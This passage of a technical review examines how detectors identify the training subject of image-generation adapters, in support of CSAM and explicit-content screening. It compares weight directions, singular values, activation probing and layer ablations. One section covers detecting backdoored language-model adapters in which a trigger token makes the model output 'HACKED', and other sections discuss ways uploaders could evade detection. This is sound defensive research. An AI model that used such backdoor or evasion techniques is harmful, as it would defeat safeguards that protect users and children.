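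A logistic regression was trained to predict which of the seven categories each adapter belonged to from its 16 u1 vectors, joined into one list. Its macro AUROC was 0.976. The age category, which is the most relevant to CSAM, scored 0.998 against the other six, and birds scored lowest at 0.945. Balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.761, compared with about 0.143 for random guessing. The classifier mostly confused birds, scenes, textures and genera with each other. A random forest reached 0.993 on a harder test of the age signal, which was to tell children, youths and adults apart within the face adapters.

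The detector also needs few examples. It reached about 0.87 with three adapters per category and levelled off near 0.97 at around 80. Gaussian probing, which has to run the image model, did slightly better on the seven categories (0.986) but worse on the age adapters (0.967 against the detector's 0.993). Combining the two methods gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each picks up something the other misses. Detectors trained separately for SDXL and FLUX scored 0.997 and 1.000 on the seven categories. However, most categories come from their own image collection, so the classifier may be recognising the collection rather than the subject, which a later section discusses.

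The researchers then ran a readout ablation, varying what the classifier received from each cross-attention update:

| Information from each update | Numbers per adapter | Macro AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top three output directions (u1, u2, u3) | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading output direction (u1) | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| Mean-pooled update | 12,480 | 0.872 |
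| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | 16 | 0.850 |

Adding u2 and u3 to u1 raises the score by only 0.006, so u1 is nearly sufficient for this task. The ablation doesn't show that u1 is necessary, because none of these tests removes u1 and keeps the rest. u2 and u3 might do almost as well on their own.

### How far "direction, not magnitude" holds

Both the direction and the magnitude of an update help identify the training subject, though direction is more accurate. A classifier given only u1 ranks 97.9% of pairs correctly. One given only the singular values, which contain no information about direction, ranks 95.9% correctly, even though there are just 128 of them per adapter, about one for every hundred entries in u1. Africa and colleagues conclude that direction identifies the subject and magnitude does not, which is hard to accept as stated given the singular-value result.

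"Magnitude" covers both an update's total size and how evenly that size is spread across its singular directions. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures only total size, while the full list of singular values captures both. The classifier's score rose from 0.850 with the norms to 0.959 with the singular values, which suggests that the spread provides a good part of the signal, although the classifier also had eight times as many inputs.

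Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found similar evidence in language models. Paul trained some adapters to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones, with identical settings. In a pilot with only six adapters, features of size did worse than chance at telling the two kinds apart (an AUROC of 0.275), while features of shape separated them perfectly. Size alone also failed to identify the training objective in larger follow-up comparisons. There, the main axis along which the complete updates varied separated the two objectives and was unrelated to the length of training, which favours direction over size as the way to identify the objective. However, a classifier trained on these adapters failed completely on adapters that Paul had built without gradient descent. It scored every one of them as healthier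 than every adapter of the kind it had learned to flag, so the features it relied on depended on how the adapters were made as well as on what they did.

The singular values of image adapters could also reflect the number of training images, not just their subject. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one to six images and predicted the number of images from the singular values, with an average error of 0.36 images. Smaller training sets produced larger singular values, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. If the number of images per adapter differed between the seven categories, the singular values could separate the categories without containing any information about what the images show. More images would also have meant more training steps, since every adapter was trained for 100 passes over its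 images.

The benchmark's check for traces of the training recipe, which a later section covers, used u1 and not the singular values, so it can't settle whether the singular values contain information about the subject. A more direct test would repeat the feature ablation on the 300 face adapters alone, with the same number of training images for each. If the singular values still separated children from adults, they would probably contain information about the subject. If their accuracy fell to chance, "direction, not magnitude" would be a fair description.

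The mean-pooled update is another way to read the output direction, although Africa and colleagues group it with the measures of magnitude. It has 12,480 entries, the same number as u1, which implies that they averaged each update over its inputs and kept one number per output. In the rank-one model, this average is w multiplied by γ and by the mean entry of a. In the earlier example, the row averages of the update are 10 and 13.3, which point in the same direction as w. With the cue (2, −1, −1), whose entries average zero, both row averages are zero and the information about w is lost. How well mean pooling works therefore depends on what the cue's entries happen to average, which would explain why it does so much worse than u1 with the same number of entries.

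### Output directions against input directions

Africa and colleagues also tried v1, the leading input direction, which on its own had a macro AUROC of 0.822 and a balanced accuracy of 0.38. Giving the classifier both vectors produced 0.977, slightly below the 0.979 for u1 alone. Input length does not explain v1's weaker result, since the 16 v1 vectors contain 12,288 numbers, almost as many as the u1 vectors.

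The paper contains a lemma that may explain the gap. Let A0 be the random matrix that A starts from, and suppose that the first gradient for the full matrix is exactly waᵀ. The gradient for A is B transposed times this matrix, which is zero because B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. (*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the starting gradients independently.) With a learning rate of η, the update after one step is

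ΔW = −ηw(A0ᵀA0a)ᵀ

The output direction is still w, but the cue a has turned into A0ᵀA0a, which depends heavily on the random start.

The effect is easiest to see at rank one, where A0 is a single row. With the same cue a = (1, 2, 2), if A0 is (1, 0, 1), the input side of the update is 3 × (1, 0, 1). If A0 is (1, −1, 0), the input side is −1 × (1, −1, 0). In both cases v1 points along A0, and the cue affects only the size and sign. Two people who trained on the same images with different random seeds would get the same u1 but unrelated v1s.

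At higher ranks, v1 aligns slightly with the cue. If the entries of A0 are independent random numbers, the cosine similarity between v1 and the true cue after the first step is about 0.14 at rank 16 with 768 inputs. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) Two adapters with the same cue but different random starts would have v1s with a similarity of about 0.02. Two random directions in this space typically have a larger similarity, about 0.04, so it would be very hard for a classifier to detect that the adapters share a cue.

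The lemma covers only the first step, after which A trains as well. Real adapters take many steps, so v1 could in principle recover the cue. Results from language models suggest that A keeps much of its random initialization. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) reports that when LLaMA2-7B was fine-tuned with different random seeds, the A matrices had little in common even on the same task, while the B matrices were more alike. With the same seed, the A matrices were very similar. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reports that this pattern reversed, though not exactly, when A started at zero and B at random.

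A second possible explanation is that v1 mainly reflects the words in the captions, while u1 reflects what the pictures look like. The inputs to these value projections come from text, so two bird adapters trained on differently worded captions could have different input directions but similar output directions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a set of adapters from a single shared A0. If v1 then did nearly as well as u1, the random start would be the main cause of the gap.

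### Input directions can still lead to a prompt

SCOPE, the system that Qiu and colleagues describe, depends on exactly the vectors that did poorly in the u1 benchmark. It takes one adapter whose subject is unknown and looks for a prompt that brings the subject out. The starting point is a formula for how strongly an update responds to an input z:

‖ΔWz‖² = σ1²(v1ᵀz)² + σ2²(v2ᵀz)² + …

Inputs that align with the leading v's therefore get the strongest response. SCOPE applies this to updates in the text encoder and in the key and value projections of cross-attention. Their inputs depend only on the prompt, so SCOPE can score a prompt without running denoising steps. For each token, it multiplies the squared alignments with v1 and v2. It then combines high-scoring words, word fragments and phrases into prompts, and improves them over 100 rounds of mixing and random changes. It runs the image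 model only on a shortlist of prompts, comparing images generated with and without the adapter.

For an adapter trained on Brad Pitt, the winning prompt contained strings such as "braddepitt". The researchers score a result by comparing the generated images with reference images of the true subject, using CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. The error is one minus the average cosine similarity, so 0 is a perfect match, and they count an error of 0.3 or less as a success.

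The researchers then replaced v1 and v2 with other directions and reran the search. This is a readout ablation of the search, because the adapter stays intact when it generates the final images.

| Directions used in the search | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Two leading input directions | 0.114 |
| Two random directions | 0.334 |
| Two trailing input directions | 0.398 |

The search did worse with random directions than with the leading ones, so its success depends on which directions it aims at. It did even worse with the trailing directions, possibly because they are perpendicular to the leading ones by construction, so aiming at them moves the search away from the inputs that matter most. A single direction was nearly enough, as with u1 in the benchmark. The error was 0.128 with v1 alone and 0.127 with four directions.

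So v1 identifies the subject poorly in one study and very well in the other. The results are compatible because the two methods use v1 differently. A subject classifier compares v1 across hundreds of adapters, and can learn only if similar subjects give similar vectors. SCOPE compares a single adapter's v1 with the text vectors of candidate prompts, which it can compute with a text encoder, so it doesn't matter whether another adapter with the same subject has a different v1.

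The first-step lemma shows how v1 can be useless for comparing adapters and still useful for finding a prompt. At rank 16, v1 has a similarity of about 0.14 with the true cue, roughly four times what is typical for a random direction. That is enough for the right words to stand out in a search, even though the v1s of two matching adapters look unrelated. For the rank-128 adapters that Qiu and colleagues trained themselves, the same calculation gives a similarity of about 0.38. These numbers describe only the first step of training.

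The effect of changing the trigger word was also consistent with the input directions encoding words. The researchers trained pairs of adapters on the same images, one with a readable name as the trigger and one with a meaningless string. The mean error was 0.129 with the names and 0.252 with the meaningless strings. The higher error is still under 0.3, so the search usually found some wording that brought out the person, but it was less accurate than with the names.

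SCOPE also worked surprisingly well when singular values were nearly tied. The researchers trained some adapters with an extra penalty that spread the update's strength across many directions, which cut the concentration measure from 0.127 to 0.013. When the spectrum is this flat, small disturbances can change which directions come first, but the mean error rose only from 0.112 to 0.162. The search missed 4% of the adapters that could still draw their subject from the original trigger.

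Neither method can fully replace the other. SCOPE returns a prompt and images that a reviewer can look at, but it has to generate those images, which rules it out for suspected CSAM in many places. The u1 detector works without generating images, but it can recognise only the kinds of subject its makers trained it on.

### Spectral signatures of backdoors in language models

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for language models that uses summary statistics of the update instead of its singular directions. The method detects adapters with a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, a backdoored model might output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". The detector computes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices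 in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread), and the kurtosis of the update's entries (how much a few extreme values dominate them). A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three model families.

The two measures of size, the largest singular value and the norm, were the weakest, as in the work on image adapters and in Paul's pilot. Used alone, they had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The share, the entropy and the kurtosis ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The researchers suggest this is because a backdoor is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so a few strong pieces dominate the update.

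The output direction also carried information about the behaviour. The researchers projected the top singular direction of one attention matrix in a Llama model onto the vocabulary and looked for words related to "HACK" among the 20 closest matches. These words never appeared for harmless adapters and rarely appeared for adapters with 1% poisoned training data. With 5% poisoned data, the highest-ranked one was fifth on average.

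Detecting a backdoor is easier than identifying a subject, because the classifier only has to detect that an update has an unusual shape. The training and test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger, so the perfect score may not carry over to other attacks. An image adapter trained openly on a harmful subject might have a spectrum similar to that of a harmless adapter trained on about as many images. A detector would then have to use the singular directions to tell them apart.

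## Layers and target modules: reading one part of the adapter at a time

Africa and colleagues tested whether the subject is easier to identify from some parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net than from others. They divided the u1 vectors of their 957-adapter benchmark by region and fitted a new classifier to each group.

| Region of the U-Net | Cross-attention blocks | Numbers per adapter | Macro AUROC |
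|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 6 | 4,480 | 0.963 |
| Mid-block | 1 | 1,280 | 0.783 |
| Decoder | 9 | 6,720 | 0.959 |
| All regions | 16 | 12,480 | 0.976 |

The encoder and the decoder each identify the subject nearly as well as the whole U-Net. Removing the nine decoder vectors would lower the detector's AUROC by only about 0.013, and removing the six encoder vectors would lower it by about 0.017. This 0.004 difference is smaller than the standard deviation across cross-validation folds (0.005), so it doesn't show that the encoder identifies the subject better than the decoder.

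This overlap helps with screening. If an uploader overwrote the updates in one half of the U-Net with noise, the platform could still identify the subject from the other half, although it would need a classifier fitted to that half alone.

### The mid-block has only one matrix to read

Africa and colleagues conclude that the signal is weakest at the mid-block, but the mid-block contributes only one matrix. A classifier can average out some errors when it has several imperfect readings of the same subject, so we would expect a lower score from one block even if all 16 were equally informative.

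A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a classifier's scores for positive and negative adapters follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.783 means that the centres of the curves are 1.1 standard deviations apart. If every block were as informative as the mid-block and the blocks made independent errors, this distance would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. Six blocks would give a distance of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.97, and nine would give 3.3 and 0.99. The real encoder and decoder score slightly below these values, so in principle all their blocks could be no more informative than the mid-block.

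However, blocks in the same adapter probably share many of their errors. Under the same bell-curve model, an encoder scoring 0.963 and a decoder scoring 0.959 would together score 0.994 if their errors were independent, but all the regions together scored only 0.976. With shared errors, each extra block helps less. The typical encoder block would then have to be better than the mid-block to explain the encoder's score, but we can't work out how much better from the region scores.

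The number of blocks seems to matter more than the number of entries. In the comparison of weight features in the previous section, the overall sizes of the 16 updates scored 0.850 with just 16 numbers per adapter. The mid-block's u1 scored lower with 1,280 numbers, all from one place. (Sizes may partly reflect the number of training images, so this comparison isn't clean either.)

A size-matched control would score each of the 16 blocks by itself, which requires no new adapters and no GPU. Five other blocks have 1,280 outputs like the mid-block, two in the encoder and three in the decoder. If those five also scored about 0.78, the mid-block would be typical for its size, and the differences between regions would come from how many blocks each region has. If they scored about 0.95, the mid-block's update would contain less information about the subject than theirs.

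As a second check, researchers could compare SDXL's mid-block with ten encoder blocks of the same width. The mid-block has ten of the model's 70 cross-attention blocks and supplies 12,800 of the detector's 83,200 numbers.

FLUX allows a fairer comparison, because the detector reads 3,072 numbers from each of its 19 double-stream blocks. Africa and colleagues found little difference between the blocks on the seven categories, where single blocks scored between 0.99 and 1.00, so one block can be enough, at least in FLUX. Scores on age varied more, from 0.94 to 1.00, but they come from only 150 adapters. Some of the best age scores may be luck, since the highest of 19 noisy measurements will usually be too high, and all 19 blocks together scored 0.978, lower than the best single blocks.

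### Removing regions from a prompt search

Qiu and colleagues ran a leave-one-out version of the region test on SCOPE, their prompt search. SCOPE sorts the updates it reads into three groups: those in the text encoder, the U-Net encoder and the U-Net decoder. It skips the mid-block, so it can't help settle the question above. The researchers withheld one group at a time from the search, with the following errors (lower is better):

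| Updates used in the search | Real people | Synthetic people | Anime characters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Without the text encoder | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Without the U-Net encoder | 0.112 | 0.271 | 0.133 | 0.151 |
| Without the U-Net decoder | 0.136 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.183 |

The average error stayed well under the 0.3 threshold for success in every case, so the search can usually succeed without any one group. Withholding the decoder hurt results most overall. The encoder mattered slightly more than the decoder for synthetic people but hardly at all for anime characters.

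These differences are hard to interpret because SCOPE builds its prompts from three words or phrases per group. Withholding a group shortens the full prompt from nine items to six, and shorter prompts might do worse whatever the missing items were. The decoder also has more blocks than the encoder. The test of singular directions included random directions as a control, and a similar control here would keep all nine items but choose three of them using random directions. In the same experiment, merging the three groups into a single pool, with no updates withheld, raised the error to 0.136, slightly worse than leaving out the text encoder, so how the search organises its candidates can matter as much as which updates it can use.

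### How Gaussian probing works

All these tests read weights, while Gaussian probing reads the adapted model's activations. Suriyakumar and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Load the adapter into its base model and draw m latents of pure random noise.
2. Run the denoising steps on each latent with an empty prompt, and never call the decoder that turns latents into pixels.
3. At every step, record the activations at a chosen layer.
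4. Average the recordings over the steps and then over the m starting latents, which gives one list of numbers for the adapter.
5. Repeat this for many adapters with known labels, and fit a linear classifier to the lists.

In its simplest form, the list for an adapter Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σ_j (1/T) Σ_t H^(t)(Δ; ν_j)

Here Δ is all the adapter's updates together, ν_j is the j-th noise latent, T is the number of denoising steps, and H^(t) is the recorded activation at step t. The length of the list depends on the layer, not the adapter's rank, so adapters of different ranks are easy to compare.

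Suriyakumar and colleagues used 30 steps and, in their controlled experiments, 1,024 latents. This requires 30,720 runs of the denoising network per adapter, whereas the u1 detector needs only some linear algebra on a CPU. In their tests on real CSAM adapters for FLUX, they could use only four latents because of computational and security constraints.

An average over four latents has 16 times the random error of an average over 1,024, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of latents. Starting every adapter from the same noise reduces this problem, since an unusual latent then affects all the adapters in a similar way. The researchers therefore fixed the random seed and used a denoising method that adds no further randomness. To check whether the particular noise mattered, they trained classifiers to distinguish averages from different sets of latents, and the classifiers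 couldn't do it.

### Why the mid-block works better for activations than for weights

Gaussian probing reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the seven categories using activations from the U-Net's mid-block, compared with only 0.783 using the mid-block's weights. Input length can't explain the gap, because averaging the activations over their 8 by 8 grid leaves 1,280 numbers, as many as in the mid-block's u1 vector.

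The explanation is that the mid-block's activations depend on much more than the mid-block's weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an approximation for small updates, which we can write out matrix by matrix:

H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J_1 vec(ΔW_1) + J_2 vec(ΔW_2) + J_3 vec(ΔW_3) + …

The left side is the change in activations that the adapter causes. On the right, vec(ΔW_i) is the update to matrix i written as one list, and J_i measures how sensitive the recorded activations are to each entry in that list. The sum has one term for each matrix that can influence the mid-block.

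If an adapter changes only the U-Net's encoder, its mid-block update is zero, so a classifier given only the mid-block's weights can do no better than chance. The mid-block's activations still change, because the encoder passes it altered features. A change to the decoder alone affects the mid-block from the second denoising step on, so 29 of the 30 activation recordings can still reflect it.

The J terms also remove from the sum any weight change that doesn't affect the model's response to noise, whereas any direction can influence a classifier that takes weights as input. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider this filtering an advantage because it favours changes that affect what the model does. A drawback is that an update that matters only when the prompt contains a certain word may have little effect on a run with an empty prompt.

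Much of the difference in mid-block activations may come from updates elsewhere in the adapter, and the average doesn't separate their effects from those of the mid-block's own updates. A high score for these activations therefore doesn't mean that the adapter stores its subject in the mid-block.

### Choosing and combining layers

Suriyakumar and colleagues started with the mid-block because earlier research had found that its activations represent high-level attributes of the image and stay consistent across denoising steps. They combined it with other layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and added recording points in the middle of the encoder and decoder for SDXL. For FLUX, they recorded both text and image activations at one layer from each third of the network, which gave six recording points.

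They then tested the layers separately on adapters from CivitAI, where the task was to distinguish ordinary adapters from those trained on adult sexual content. No layer was best on every measure. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the best single choice was cross-attention in the encoder. The theory that motivated the choice of the mid-block was a reasonable starting point, but it did not identify the best layer for these two models. The FLUX layers all performed about equally well.

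Combining layers improved on the best single layer in all three base models. The researchers tried four ways of doing this:

- joining all the activations into one long list for a single classifier
- averaging the predictions of separate classifiers, one per layer
- averaging them with learned weights
- training a further classifier on the separate predictions

The best method varied between base models, but by so little that the choice hardly matters.

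Weight classifiers also benefit slightly from combining layers. Using all 16 blocks instead of the encoder's six raised u1's AUROC by 0.013. Han and colleagues' classifier for celebrity adapters has a separate stage that relates the updates of different matrices to each other, and removing that stage lowered performance slightly but consistently.

Combining weights with activations helps more than adding further weights. Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on 860 adapters that had both. Activations were better at identifying birds, scenes and textures, while u1 was better on age, wildlife genera, land cover and objects. Balanced accuracy was 0.743 for u1 and 0.816 for Gaussian probing, and it rose to between 0.88 and 0.90 when the researchers combined them. One way of combining them used whichever classifier was more confident about a given adapter, which was u1 for 52% of the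 adapters.

### Attention and feed-forward updates

Researchers can divide an adapter by target module instead of by region. Africa and colleagues compared cross-attention with self-attention on two base models. In a smaller test with four content categories, they also compared cross-attention with feed-forward and projection layers.

| Test | Adapters | Cross-attention | Other module | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
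| Self-attention, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 957 | 0.979 | 0.937 | 0.982 |
| Self-attention, SDXL | 948 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Feed-forward or projection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 120 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The only clear difference is in the first row. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier that reads self-attention ranks 6.3% of pairs wrongly, three times as many as one that reads cross-attention (2.1%). This makes some sense, because the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention, and an adapter has to connect its subject to words. But self-attention layers never receive the prompt directly and still give a high score of 0.937, so information about the subject clearly isn't confined to the layers that handle text.

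Adding self-attention to cross-attention raised the score by 0.003. The same 16 cross-attention vectors scored 0.976 in one experiment and 0.979 in another, so a gain of this size may be noise.

The modules can't be ranked from the other two rows, because all the scores are close to the maximum. In the bell-curve model from earlier, an AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to curves four standard deviations apart. A module with a much stronger signal, with curves six standard deviations apart, would have an AUROC of 0.99999, only 0.002 higher. That difference is too small to measure with 120 adapters. If the four categories had 30 adapters each, each category would have 2,700 pairs to rank, and a score of 0.998 would mean getting about five of them wrong, which a single unusual adapter could cause.

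For the same reason, the SDXL result shows only that self-attention and cross-attention are each informative enough for an easy task, not that they are equally informative.

Researchers could make the task harder by giving the classifier fewer examples, so that the scores fall below the ceiling. With three training adapters per category, the u1 detector's AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was only about 0.87, which leaves room for one module to do visibly better than another. They could also use more similar categories, such as closely related genera of birds.

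The "cross-attention" detector for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also reads only the value projections, because these were the cross-attention matrices that all the adapters in the collection had in common. The scores of 0.976 and 0.979 therefore don't measure how well the key, query or output projections identify a subject, and those might do better or worse. This detector could not be used on an adapter that changed only the cross-attention keys and queries.

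### What public adapters change

How often would a platform meet an adapter that a cross-attention detector can't read? Africa and colleagues collected model descriptions and file metadata for 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. They could work out the target modules for 92.4% of them from the weight files, with the following results:

| Modules that the adapter changes | Share |
|---|---|
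| Attention and feed-forward or projection layers | 64.2% |
| Feed-forward or projection layers only | 20.5% |
| Attention only | 13.1% |
| Includes convolutions | 2.2% |

About 12,000 adapters, or one in five, have no attention updates. The AUROC of 0.976 doesn't reflect this, because every adapter in the benchmark had the updates that the detector needs. If harmful adapters use the same modules as other adapters, even a perfect cross-attention detector would miss about a fifth of them. The figure could be higher, since the survey doesn't separate cross-attention from self-attention, and some of the "attention only" adapters may lack the matrices that the detector reads.

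The obvious remedy is to read feed-forward updates too, and the score of 0.998 on 120 adapters suggests that this would work. However, the researchers also read both module types together in that test, so those adapters must have had updates of both types. An adapter trained only on feed-forward layers may store its subject differently. Many people share such adapters, which suggests that feed-forward layers can hold a subject well enough to be useful. The missing experiment is to train adapters on feed-forward layers alone and see whether a detector can still identify their subjects. Gaussian probing would need a smaller adjustment, or none, because feed-forward updates affect the activations it already records.

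The survey also shows how much the results depend on the base model. FLUX accounted for 68.7% of the adapters, SDXL for 18.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4.0%. The comparison of encoder, mid-block and decoder therefore applies directly to only a small and ageing share of uploads. For FLUX, the detector ignores the 38 single-stream blocks, so it would have no weights to analyse in adapters trained only on those blocks, such as Yang and colleagues' adapters.

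Metadata can show some of how an adapter was trained, but only when the training software records it. About 21% of the adapters came with a detailed training record from one popular program. Another 45% came from a program that saves little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, 12.4% were trained with a rare trigger word and 1.6% with extra images to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Only 22 were trained with both, a known way to hide a subject behind a trigger. Uploaders can edit or delete these records, so the true number of such adapters may be higher.

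### Adapters that change only the text encoder

In the same records, 49.5% of the 13,224 adapters changed the text encoder. Most of these probably changed the U-Net too, but they didn't have to. An adapter that changes only the text encoder can't make the U-Net able to draw anything new, but it can make a harmless word produce the text vector of something the base model can already draw. Because the U-Net's weights don't change, a detector that reads only those weights has no input. Africa and colleagues did not test their method on the text encoder and name this as an open problem.

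Suriyakumar and colleagues measured the effect of this gap. For their controlled experiments, they trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography for each base model, randomly assigning each adapter to change the text encoder, the denoising network or both. About a third therefore changed only the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, recording activations in both the text encoder and the U-Net raised the AUROC by 0.067 over the better of the two alone. It raised recall, the share of pornographic adapters that the classifier caught, by 28 percentage points.

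That gain is close to the share of adapters that changed only the text encoder, which was a third. The researchers report that probing the U-Net alone misses those adapters entirely. Although the U-Net uses the text encoder's output, it probably misses them because the prompt is empty and so contains none of the words whose vectors the adapter has changed. The gains were smaller on SDXL and FLUX.

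The text encoder's weights also contain usable information. Qiu and colleagues include them in SCOPE, and the search became slightly less accurate without them. But SCOPE still had the U-Net's updates in that test, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't show how much a detector could learn from the text encoder alone. A keep-one test would measure that directly by fitting a classifier to the text encoder's updates and scoring it on adapters that changed only the text encoder.

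## Ruling out training recipe, update size and dataset identity

A classifier that separates two groups of adapters may be using any difference between them, and an ablation finds the components where that difference is clearest. Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish three signals that an adapter can carry:

- Development artefacts are traces of how someone trained the adapter, such as its rank, learning rate, number of training steps and choice of target modules.
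- Dataset identity is whatever adapters trained on the same image collection have in common, such as traces of the collection's typical resolution, framing or compression.
- Content is what the training images show.

A platform might want to use all three, because missing a CSAM adapter is so harmful. Suriyakumar and colleagues object that uploaders can easily change how they train an adapter without changing what it draws, so a detector that relies on artefacts may soon stop working. For an ablation, the more basic objection is that we can't locate the concept from a trace of the training recipe.

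### How each signal can point to the wrong component

Some traces of the training recipe are easier to detect in one part of the U-Net than in another. When Salama and colleagues predicted the number of training images, they found that the singular values of decoder layers were more informative than those of encoder layers. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that the decoder overfits more easily. Suppose that researchers train explicit adapters on ten images each and ordinary adapters on 50. A classifier that uses singular values to tell them apart would probably do better with the decoder than with the encoder, even if explicit content left equally strong traces in both. The researchers would conclude that the decoder stores explicit content, when they had only found where the number of images is easiest to detect.

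The training recipe also determines which components an adapter contains. Among the public SDXL adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues collected, at least half of the ordinary ones contained exactly 792 weight arrays, while at least a quarter of the explicit ones contained 834 or more. If the extra arrays belonged to the text encoder, for example, a classifier could learn that adapters with a text-encoder update are more often explicit, regardless of the values in that update. An ablation would then identify the text encoder as the component that carries the concept.

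Neural networks are surprisingly good at identifying which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), four of the five network designs trained to do this for large image collections were right more than 80% of the time, and even AlexNet, a much older design, reached 77.8%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) repeats this kind of test with five web-scale collections and traces the networks' success to low-level resolution cues rather than image content. Resizing every image to 512 by 512 pixels before training an adapter doesn't necessarily remove such cues, because an enlarged small image is still blurry. If one category's images were blurrier than another's, the difference might be clearest in the U-Net layers that work on the finest grid, and a researcher could wrongly conclude from an ablation that those layers carry the subject.

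Even image content can mislead if the groups differ in more than the concept of interest. For example, if all the explicit images are drawings and all the ordinary ones are photographs, the most useful component may be the one that best reflects drawing style.

### Update size in public SDXL adapters

To see whether artefacts matter in practice, Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI, about half of them trained on adult sexual content. They labelled the adapters using metadata, user reports and an automatic check of the sample images. Many of the files recorded how their makers had trained them, and the typical recipes differed:

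| Median | Ordinary adapters | Explicit adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 64 |
| α | 16 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Training steps | 1,616 | 1,776 |
| Training images | 360 | 590 |

The two groups overlap a lot. For example, the middle half of the learning rates runs from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in both. Still, higher learning rates and more steps tend to produce larger updates, so a classifier could do fairly well using update size.

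The researchers compared Gaussian probing, which uses the adapted model's activations on random noise, with a classifier that uses the weights. To shorten the weight classifier's input, they multiplied each layer's weights by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the size of an update. Gaussian probing reached an AUROC of 0.924, and the classifier on projected weights reached 0.920. But a third classifier, which received only the Frobenius norm of each layer, performed about as well as the one on projected weights. The weight classifier could therefore have reached its score without using the direction of any update.

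The difference in size probably comes more from training habits than explicit content. In their controlled experiments, Suriyakumar and colleagues chose each adapter's recipe at random, with ranks from 4 to 256, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, and one to 1,000 steps. The ordinary and explicit adapters then had similar norms. An ablation of the U-Net's regions on the public adapters could easily rank the regions by how well they reflect the learning rate.

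### Setting every layer to the same size

Next, the researchers tested classifiers trained on unmodified adapters on adapters in which every layer's update was scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. For the weight classifier, this is a readout ablation of magnitude, which removes one number per layer and keeps the directions and the relative strengths of the singular values.

| Method | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, unit norm |
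|---|---|---|
| Projected weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The weight classifier's false positive rate also rose by 20%. Its drop in AUROC is hard to measure precisely because the confidence interval grew from ±0.012 to ±0.095, and the upper end of the new interval, 0.927, is above the original score.

The researchers also reused the old classifier, which had not been trained on unit-norm adapters, so part of the drop may not reflect lost information. Retraining it on them would settle this. If the new classifier scored 0.92, the directions and relative strengths would be enough to identify explicit adapters. A score still near 0.83 would mean that size had contributed to the original result.

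Rescaling generally changes what the adapter does, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as an attack that preserves the adapter's behaviour. If one layer's update has a norm of 4 and another's has a norm of 0.5, setting both to 1 cuts the first to a quarter of its strength and doubles the second, so the images would change, perhaps a great deal. The experiment therefore shows that the weight classifier depends on update size, but not that an uploader could evade it this way and still have a working adapter. The change in behaviour makes the result for Gaussian probing more impressive, since the activations it uses depend on the size of each update.

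Africa and colleagues ran a similar test on their age adapters, and the AUROC of the u1 detector stayed at 0.992, as it had to, because rescaling an update doesn't change u1. A separate test is needed to rule out other ways the recipe could affect u1. For example, a long training run could end with a different leading direction from a short one.

### Telling datasets of the same kind apart

To separate content from dataset identity, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two datasets an adapter came from. Each pair contained two ordinary datasets, two explicit ones, or one of each. A method that detects only whether content is explicit should succeed on the mixed pairs and do no better than chance on the others, while one that distinguishes datasets should succeed on every pair.

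For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing gave the results expected of an ideal method, with AUROCs near chance for datasets of the same kind and high for datasets of different kinds. The projected weights separated datasets whether or not they were of the same kind. On SDXL, the Gaussian probing results seemed to reflect both content and dataset identity.

The researchers also tested both methods on adapters from datasets that they had left out of training entirely, one ordinary and one explicit at a time. The results fit awkwardly with the pairwise test:

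| Base model | Does Gaussian probing separate datasets of the same kind? | Better method on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hardly | Projected weights |
| SDXL | Partly | Gaussian probing |
| FLUX | Hardly | Projected weights |

In each case, the method that did better on unseen datasets could also tell datasets of the same kind apart. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the advantage of the projected weights to artefacts that an uploader could manipulate. They could be right if, for instance, most explicit collections share a typical resolution. But recognising the particular datasets used in training can't directly help with a new one, and the better method may instead detect detailed content. That would also let it separate two ordinary datasets, which usually differ in what they show as well as in image quality. One might consist mainly of paintings, for example,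 and another of street photographs.

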